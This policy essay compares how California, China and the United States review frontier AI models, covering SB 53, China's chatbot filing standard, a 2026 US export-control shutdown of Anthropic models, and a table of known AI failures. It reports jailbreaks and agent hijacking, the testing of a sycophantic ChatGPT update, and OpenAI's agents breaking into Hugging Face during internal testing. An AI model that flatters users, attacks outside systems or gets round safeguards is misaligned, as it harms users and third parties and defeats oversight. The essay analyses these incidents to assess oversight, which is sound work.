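An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework will approve a company that followed a weak one. The two companies imagined earlier, one that withheld 5 dangerous models and one that released all 10, could both fully comply with SB 53.

Making promises enforceable may encourage companies to promise less. The attorney general can prove a breach of a precise commitment in court more easily than a breach of a vague one, which leaves the company a defence, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A company about to break its framework can also change it first and publish its reasons within 30 days. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If the law requires a company to report what its assessments find but sets no minimum for them, the company has a reason to do fewer or do them badly.

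Supporters reply that publication makes a weak framework visible, so customers, journalists and legislators can compare it with others. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can't legally present weak precautions as strong ones. These are good replies if somebody acts on the information. But disclosure rules give much less protection to people outside the company who would suffer from an accident but can't influence its decisions.

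This objection applies less to the European law, because the Act itself requires companies to reduce systemic risks, so a company could follow its own framework fully and still break the law. But the AI Office has to decide which precautions are adequate, and Mills notes that there are no settled standards for the evaluations it would rely on.

California may now add its own minimum requirements. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, published on 18 November. The state would write baseline safety standards, and independent organisations would test and verify models throughout training, development and use. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit AI systems that design their own successors. Two years earlier, Newsom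 had vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. OpenAI had also opposed that bill, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53.

These changes would bring California much closer to state review. Companies could no longer set the minimum themselves, though they could still decide how to exceed it. Singer and colleagues expected the law to develop in roughly this way, since its first purpose was to produce evidence for later rules. But the evidence that prompted the recommendations came largely from incidents that SB 53 had not required anyone to report.

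In December, on the first day of the new legislative session, California lawmakers introduced bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on self-improving AI. Congress may soon override any that become law. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), though no one had formally introduced it when the article was published. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

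## What China's state review tests

Chinese officials, unlike California's, can test a chatbot before launch and block it. China's record therefore helps settle the dispute over whether state reviewers look for the failures that matter.

Until 2020 China hardly regulated AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the years from 2017 until then the "Go-Go Era", when the government set ambitious goals and spent heavily. China has since regulated one technology at a time, from recommendation algorithms in March 2022 to chatbots with human-like personalities in 2026, as the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) set out in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also monitors and censors online discussion. Under rules issued in July 2023, a chatbot's answers must represent "core socialist values". A company must also assess and file any generative AI service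 that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

### From a finished chatbot to a filing number

Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a detailed account of how filing works. Bit Wise, which is a pseudonym, studied official documents and interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. At that time, a company with a new public chatbot typically went through these steps:

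1. The company filed its algorithm with the CAC. This older procedure also applies to recommendation algorithms and was largely a formality.
2. It tested the chatbot itself and prepared a safety self-assessment, a user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It opened test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace office could question the chatbot before launch. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced this testing.
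4. If the officials were dissatisfied, the company adjusted the model and they tested it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. Once they accepted the chatbot, the authorities published the filing and the company could launch.

The lawyers disagreed about whether the company or the regulator started the fuller review, and about whether provincial officials ran tests or only forwarded documents to Beijing. The procedure also kept changing, so two companies that filed a few months apart could have different experiences.

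Later accounts describe much the same structure. Yin, Deng and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), call it "dual filing", in which a company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office. Specialised agencies now help companies pass the tests (Woo, *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*). In Beijing, officials offer companies one-on-one guidance. They said in February 2026 that the average filing took two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Certification under the Common Criteria usually takes much longer.

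A company that builds an application on somebody else's filed model can register it with the local cyberspace office, which is simpler than filing. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for foreign companies, explains that a company can usually write its own prompts and still qualify for registration. If it changes the model's weights or safety layer, it will probably need a full filing. This distinction is sensible because retraining can remove a model's safeguards.

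### Registration or licensing

Two scholars reached nearly opposite conclusions about how much control filing gives the state. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, wrote that, according to lawyers, many companies no longer needed a licence and were "merely required to register" their safety assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, wrote that officials treated registration "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they thought a model was safe enough.

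The written law fits Zhang's view better. The 2023 rules refer companies to the filing procedure for recommendation algorithms, which lets them file up to ten working days after a service starts. China has many such registries, including ones for construction projects and books, and Sheehan notes that most only create a record for the government.

In practice, though, officials could test a public chatbot before launch and keep it offline. Bit Wise considered this clear, even though other details were not. This amounts to de facto licensing, because companies need official approval to release a model even though no law requires it. Zhang's lawyers may have been describing one of the lighter procedures, in which case both scholars were right about different products. But Sheehan's description is more accurate for a company launching its own public chatbot.

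Outsiders can't tell how often officials use this power. The government publishes only successful filings, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45 percent had completed a filing. The rest weren't necessarily held up in review, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

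The number of successful filings has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Officials therefore accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

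Growth like this could mean that more companies applied, that officials became more efficient or that they checked less. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and might reserve the thorough review for riskier models. The number of filings doesn't show whether it did.

### The standard behind the tests

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and describes what a generative AI service should achieve and how to test it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

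In the name GB/T 45654, "GB" marks a Chinese national standard and "T" means that it is recommended. China also has mandatory standards, such as the one on labelling AI-generated content that DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes. Although GB/T 45654 is not mandatory, companies have a strong reason to follow it because it exists partly to support filing. A company could try to satisfy officials another way, but it would risk delaying its launch.

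The 41 organisations that drafted the standard include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud, as well as universities, government bodies and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Involving companies gave the drafters access to people who build the models, but it also let those companies influence the test they would have to pass.

A company also prepares much of its own test. It should have:

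- at least 10,000 blocked or monitored keywords, which it updates every week
- at least 2,000 questions for checking the content of answers
- at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse
- at least 500 questions that it should not refuse.

The company should update each set of questions every month. The last set stops the company from passing by having its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. The questions in that set cover subjects including China's political system, history, "heroic martyrs", gender, age and health. A chatbot therefore has to answer many political questions in a way that officials accept.

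The standard also covers training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a company should check a sample and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Testers later examine at least 4,000 items by hand for each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. They also check a larger sample with software, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable.

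### The 31 risks

The content questions must cover 31 risks, which the standard divides into five groups.

| Kind of risk | Number | Examples | Minimum questions on each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subverting the state, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
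| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can divide the other 870 among the risks as it likes. The *Wall Street Journal*'s phrase "2,000-question ideological test" is only partly right, because at least 730 of the questions must concern discrimination, commercial violations, personal rights or sensitive services, and the political group also includes terrorism and pornography. Many Western reviewers would also want to know whether a chatbot discriminates or reveals private information.

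Political control is still a central purpose of the review. In an experiment described in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, researchers asked three Chinese chatbots the same sensitive questions in Chinese. All three closely followed the official line on China's political system and territorial claims. This is what officials want, but the experiment can't show how much of it is due to filing rather than China's other censorship rules.

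### An example of passing and failing

For the content test, testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the company's set and judge the chatbot's answers by hand. They also check the answers to at least 1,000 questions with software that looks for keywords or classifies the answers. In each check, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. They then draw at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal sets.

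An invented chatbot gets these results:

| Check | Questions | Result | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, judged by people | 1,000 | 930 acceptable (93%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| Content, judged by software | 1,000 | 915 acceptable (91.5%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 | 288 refused (96%) | At least 95% | Pass |
| Questions it should not refuse | 300 | 18 refused (6%) | At most 5% | Fail |

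A chatbot must pass every check, so this one fails for being too cautious. It refused 18 of the questions in the last row, and the limit is 15. The company retrains it to refuse less often. If the new version answers four more of the questions in the third row, it will refuse 284 of them, or 94.7 percent, and fail that check instead. This helps explain why a company may need several rounds of adjustment.

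A 90 percent pass mark allows up to 10 percent bad answers, but the questions are meant to provoke them, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer. The mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, and a company can then use keyword filters and other software to block some of the remaining bad answers.

The more serious weakness is that the pass mark applies to all the risks together. If 50 of a company's 2,000 questions are about terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A chatbot could give an unacceptable answer to all 25 and still score 97.5 percent if its other answers were acceptable. The refusal test might not reveal the problem either. If 20 of the 500 questions the chatbot should refuse are about terrorism, about 12 will appear in a sample of 300. The chatbot could answer all 12, refuse everything else and pass with 96 percent.

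Officials who question the chatbot themselves might notice such a pattern, and they don't have to accept it just because the average is good. But a company that relied only on the standard's pass marks could miss it.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

The list of 31 risks has no entry for help with making weapons, skill at cyberattacks or loss of control of a model, though some of its broader entries partly cover the first two. For example, instructions for making a bomb might count as promoting terrorism or violence, endangering someone's health, or "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". A company that wrote good test questions for those entries would learn something about whether its chatbot gives dangerous help.

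The standard's tests of answers and refusals would reveal much less about what a model is capable of than about how it responds to test questions. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent passes, whether or not it could give correct instructions. If it could, a user who finds a jailbreak, or downloads the weights and removes the safeguards, could still get them. To measure this danger, testers would have to work around the refusals and run human uplift tests, which measure how much a model improves people's ability to do a task. The standard's tests of answers and refusals don't measure this.

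The standard also covers some security problems outside the list of 31 risks. Companies should monitor user input for injection attacks and regularly check models for backdoors. Both precautions are useful, and the second addresses the kind of hidden trigger that the Sleeper Agents researchers planted in their model. However, the testers mainly look for written procedures and records of the company's checks. A company could have complete records and still miss a backdoor if its method can't find hidden triggers.

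Filing also applies mainly to services for the public. Bit Wise found that officials interpreted this fairly broadly and might include some products for businesses. But a company doesn't have to file a model that it uses only in its own research. Some of the most worrying failures have happened at that stage, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Officials may test for risks that the standard doesn't list. The CAC doesn't publish the questions it or its contractors ask, so outsiders can't rule out that officials also test for knowledge of weapons. But the insiders Bit Wise interviewed all agreed that content would be the main concern.

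### What newer frameworks and laws add

Chinese officials have recognised the more extreme dangers in other documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which they revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control, cyberattacks and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with danger thresholds, similar to those of American companies.

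The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is binding. It considerably increased penalties and placed stricter duties on operators of critical information infrastructure, according to Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026). These duties might make a power company harder to attack, but they don't require an AI developer to test whether its model could carry out such an attack. The law's new article on AI commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision, but doesn't set a test that models must pass.

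China may eventually adopt a more general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a draft by scholars at China University of Political Science and Law that would tighten control of advanced AI systems, but the draft has no legal effect. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) notes that the government's main planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on an AI law. The Carnegie Endowment also sees international discussions of AI gaining influence over Chinese policy, which makes future rules more likely to cover these dangers.

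China's review covers more than political speech, and officials can extend it to new risks within months. On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued binding rules for chatbots that simulate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. According to the University of Cologne, the rules treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. They took effect on 15 July, and one such chatbot service was among the 133 services that completed a filing in September and October.

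### Checks after launch

Under the standard, companies should repeat their safety assessment after an important update. They should also employ enough people to monitor the service, handle complaints, fix problems and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content. They should send security patches for models that run on a phone. Bit Wise found signs that officials stay in contact with companies after launch, much as they do with social media platforms.

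The state also removes products and content after launch. By July 2026 the first stage of a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree. Three months later the registry listed only 2,200 services and applications. If officials count products in roughly the same way for both figures, most of the 14,000 had never gone through filing or registration, which means many products reach the public without review.

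The published totals don't show how many of these products were dangerous and how many had merely offended the censors. Officials disagree about how strict to be. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some worry too much regulation will hold back Chinese AI. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while companies compete fiercely and release new models often.

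Even so, unlike reviewers in many other systems, Chinese officials don't have to wait for a company to volunteer a public chatbot for testing, and they can act on a bad result. The same procedure could cover dangerous capabilities, but adding weapons to the list of 31 risks would not be enough. Censors may tolerate a chatbot that gives one bad answer in ten about a sensitive period of history, but a single working recipe for a nerve agent could kill many people. Officials would need a separate pass mark for answers about weapons, testers who know which recipes work, and access to models that companies have not yet released.

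## How the United States came to control model releases in 2026

Chinese officials built up their power to hold back chatbots through several years of published rules. American officials began using a similar power over frontier models within one month, June 2026, without a new law. The episode is the best American evidence so far on whether a state can use such a power with skill and restraint.

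### The order of 2 June

The Trump administration began by removing oversight. In January 2025 it revoked an order that would have had the Commerce Department collect red-team results for powerful models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The administration's attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking.

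A draft order would have given the government 90 days to review a model. President Donald Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking skill to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not define a trusted partner or set a date by which everyone else may use the model. The test covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological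 weapon would not qualify a model.

Developers don't have to take part. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House also said on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", PBS reported. But another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

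### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters, 2026).

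Three days later, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately notifies one company that it needs a licence to export something. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

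Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Since Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone.

The legal basis was uncertain. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to people from every foreign country. It is also unclear whether a foreigner who types a question and reads the answer has received an export, because the model's weights never leave the company's servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted existing law went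 that far. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the restriction in court on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

### The danger officials named and the evidence they gave

Officials described two dangers. Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but did not explain what the models would help them do. Officials also told Anthropic verbally about a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

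David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March, gave a much more alarming account. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused and the government used export controls as a last resort.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). It later tested other models on the same material and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, a foreign intelligence agency could have obtained the same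 help without Fable 5.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others reached it too. A security researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings said the team had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI", according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

The government answered publicly in July, when members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said that CAISI, which is part of the department, makes such assessments, but he cited no test result that contradicted Anthropic's.

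### What changed before the models returned

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

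The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that it stops the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes the product somewhat worse for users.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future releases, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic itself promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and offered staff and computing power for joint research. Outsiders can't tell which of these concessions the government required.

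According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is hard to reconcile with a worldwide ban, unless CAISI judged only the safeguards and other officials had secret information about who was trying to get around them.

### Whether the shutdown prevented harm

Neither Lutnick's published statements nor Kessler's reported testimony identifies an attack that the shutdown stopped. An attack that never happened leaves little trace, and officials might have reason to keep any evidence secret. But without that evidence, outsiders can credit the shutdown with at most the new classifier and Anthropic's promises. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, government pressure produced the fix. How much the fix improved safety depends on how much the jailbreak added to what attackers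 could already do, and Anthropic's tests suggest it added almost nothing.

The shutdown's harm is easier to see than its benefit. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Allied governments had been using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems, according to Just Security, and some European politicians took the shutdown as a warning against relying on American technology. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, concluded that the order was aimed at attackers but hurt defenders. On the public evidence, the shutdown looks more like a response to a false alarm than to a real threat.

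### OpenAI's limited preview

Before the government had settled its dispute with Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 government-approved companies (*OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, Axios, 2026).

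OpenAI wrote that it was limiting the preview at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for broad release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
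|---|---|---|
| When officials intervened | Three days after release | Before release |
| How they intervened | A licence requirement backed by penalties | A request |
| Danger they named | Foreign military intelligence use and a jailbreak | Security concerns |
| Who could use the model at first | Nobody outside Anthropic | About 20 approved companies |
| Time until full clearance | 18 days | 12 days from the preview |

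Officials handled GPT-5.6 better than Anthropic's case in some respects. They acted before customers depended on the model, and CAISI tested it before the final decision. But they gave an even vaguer reason, so outsiders can't judge whether the 12 days were necessary.

### A framework that stayed secret

The order had given agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished, but it did not release the document, the test measures or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Companies at a White House meeting accepted the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered.

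The order classifies the hacking test and its threshold, but not the framework (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of presidential power, sued for the framework on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). More than two dozen groups from the left and the right also asked for the framework's release, according to Semafor.

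On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 relevant records and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it on several grounds, including national security.
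- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the record that the government cited on its legal authority. It withheld this as confidential advice.
- The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The government said that it had taken the names from confidential customer lists.

The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving customers more than a month before they finished the framework and continued to do so afterwards.

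The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. The hacking test stays useful when its questions are secret, and spies might use a list of customers with early access to choose targets. But these reasons don't justify withholding how it chooses trusted partners, how long a review can take or how a company can appeal. A company preparing a chatbot for China can at least read the pass marks in a published standard, although officials there also keep their questions secret.

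### Emergency measure, licensing or lack of preparation

The argument that the June shutdown was a justified emergency measure depends mostly on Sacks's account. If a trusted company had shown that Fable 5 could produce a working cyber weapon and Anthropic would not act, officials had to decide quickly. Trying to prevent an attack on a power grid might justify almost three weeks without a model, even if the danger later turned out to be exaggerated. But the same reasoning would have applied to other models with comparable hacking ability, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them.

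Critics of the administration say it has created de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now sets the standards, chooses the early users and decides when the public gets a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June shutdown the worst version of licensing, because officials acted arbitrarily and after the release. The Center for American Progress also says the shutdown starkly contradicts the order's disclaimer. That is a fair political criticism, but the disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models, so it didn't stop officials from using export law.

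A "voluntary" scheme can bind a company if refusing is expensive enough. Suppose a new model earns $20 million a day, and giving the government early access would delay its launch by 5 days, costing $100 million. A 19-day shutdown would cost $380 million. The company is better off cooperating if doing so reduces the chance of a shutdown by more than about 26 percentage points. If the government can finish its review while the company is still running its own tests, the review adds no delay, and even a tiny reduction is enough.

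Kessler made the threat fairly plain when a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next company come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". However, a threat encourages cooperation only if companies believe cooperating will protect them. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 and, by one account, received its approval, but officials restricted the model anyway.

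Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that large developers also gain from taking part, because they help write the rules and choose the trusted partners, which may protect them from smaller competitors. This would explain why leading companies accepted the order calmly, although they also had reason to fear the alternative.

Other critics blame a lack of preparation. The Brennan Center points out that the Commerce Department acted before the new classified test could have been ready. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which the order required to help set up the test, had lost a third of its staff and most of its senior career officials. Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed Lutnick's letter, because the rules didn't require it. Skipping that review let the department act within hours, but gave experts elsewhere in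 government less chance to catch a mistake.

More testing alone would not have settled the dispute, because officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak must be before a model should come off the market. The US and British governments and several private organisations had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

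Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the scale's first point if weaker models can do the same things. The scale would have given both sides a specific claim to test, though it would not have made officials accept Anthropic's results. An outside tester could have given the same task to Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 and compared the answers within days.

The evidence fits both critical readings better than the emergency one. Officials had no standard for withdrawing a model, so they improvised with export law. The threat of using it again gave their later requests much of the force of a licensing system. The framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it has since replaced that improvisation with consistent rules.

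### Equal treatment

The administration had been fighting Anthropic before June. In February the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center. After the shutdown, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events had vindicated the Pentagon's decision to expel Anthropic.

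This history makes retaliation plausible but doesn't prove it. Amazon's report gave officials a reason to act that had nothing to do with the Pentagon, and the White House restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, though the two developers had very different relations with the administration. OpenAI's restriction was milder, but that may be because officials had more time before the model's launch.

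Smaller developers may not learn in time what the government expects, because they lack the contacts that large companies have. OpenAI sent experts to Washington for weeks, and Anthropic met officials virtually every day in June. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters rather than transparent rules that apply equally to everyone.

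An outsider checking for favouritism would need to know the threshold for restricting a model and how different companies' models scored, including those the government let through. The same information would help show whether officials were missing dangerous models or holding back safe ones. The order lets the government share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but gives the public no right to see them.

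## Who has caught AI failures so far

The US government doesn't publish a record of the dangerous models it has caught, so the best evidence about different reviewers comes from individual failures that became public. The table lists eight from 2025 and 2026, which illustrate different kinds of reviewer but aren't a representative sample.

| Failure | Who noticed it | Stage | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
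| A ChatGPT update flattered users (April 2025) | Users, after some of OpenAI's testers had doubts | After release | OpenAI withdrew the update | 4 days after full release |
| Attackers could hijack ChatGPT's agent (2025) | CAISI | After release | OpenAI fixed the flaws | 1 business day after the report |
| Grok undressed people in photographs (December 2025) | Users and the people pictured | After release | Two countries blocked Grok, and X restricted it | About 3 weeks |
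| Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking (early 2026) | Anthropic | Before release | Anthropic gave it only to selected partners | A few weeks of testing |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Hugging Face, though OpenAI had seen warning signs | During internal testing | Hugging Face removed the intruders, and OpenAI shut down the main model | Days for Hugging Face, 9 days for OpenAI |
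| Agents acted against real people and organisations during a test (July 2026) | AISI | After release | AISI stopped the test | AISI began investigating within an hour of noticing |
| Chatbots gave wrong voting information (October 2026) | A nonprofit | After release | Microsoft said it had improved its answers | Unknown |
| AI products broke Chinese rules (2026) | Chinese officials | After release | Officials acted against more than 14,000 products | Unknown |

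In six of the eight cases, customers already had the system when someone noticed the failure. Only Anthropic found a danger in its own model before releasing it. The times are hard to compare because some start at the release, some at the first sign of trouble and some on the day a tester reported the flaw.

### What developers found by themselves

Anthropic's staff tested Mythos Preview for several weeks and found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing with partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Willison quotes Anthropic as expecting other developers to have similar models before long.

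Maintainers have since fixed hundreds of the flaws, so the ability was real, although an announcement like this also advertises the model and gives a company a reason to exaggerate. Outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's decision in advance. The public had learned of Mythos only through a leak in March. In June, officials disagreed with Anthropic about who could safely use the next version and briefly put it under export controls.

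A year earlier, OpenAI had missed a less dangerous fault. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them even when they were angry or mistaken. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in automated tests and that users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users soon complained, and by 29 April the company had restored the previous version.

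OpenAI had a warning before release but gave more weight to its numbers than to its testers' impressions. The trial could have hidden the problem, since people often enjoy flattery. The company fixed the fault quickly once users complained, and because it ran the model on its own servers, it could fix it for everyone at once.

### Government testers by invitation

CAISI and AISI test company systems only when the companies agree, but they have found flaws that the developers had missed. OpenAI let CAISI study ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a browser and other tools for its user, before its launch in July 2025. CAISI then tested the released version and found two new security flaws. The flaws seemed useless to an attacker on their own, but CAISI combined them with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent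 was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

AISI looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports. OpenAI had given the testers unusual access, including versions of its models that rarely refuse requests and the written reasoning of its safety monitor. Government testers also found a jailbreak that got around Anthropic's safeguards for many kinds of request. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of patching that one attack, as it explained in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

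This is how supporters of voluntary testing hope it will work. The testers had skills and access that ordinary users lack, and the companies wanted to fix the flaws. But the companies wrote these accounts, so readers can't tell whether the testers also reported problems that the companies didn't fix. Early access also didn't guarantee that testers would find flaws before release. Customers were already using ChatGPT agent when CAISI found its flaws.

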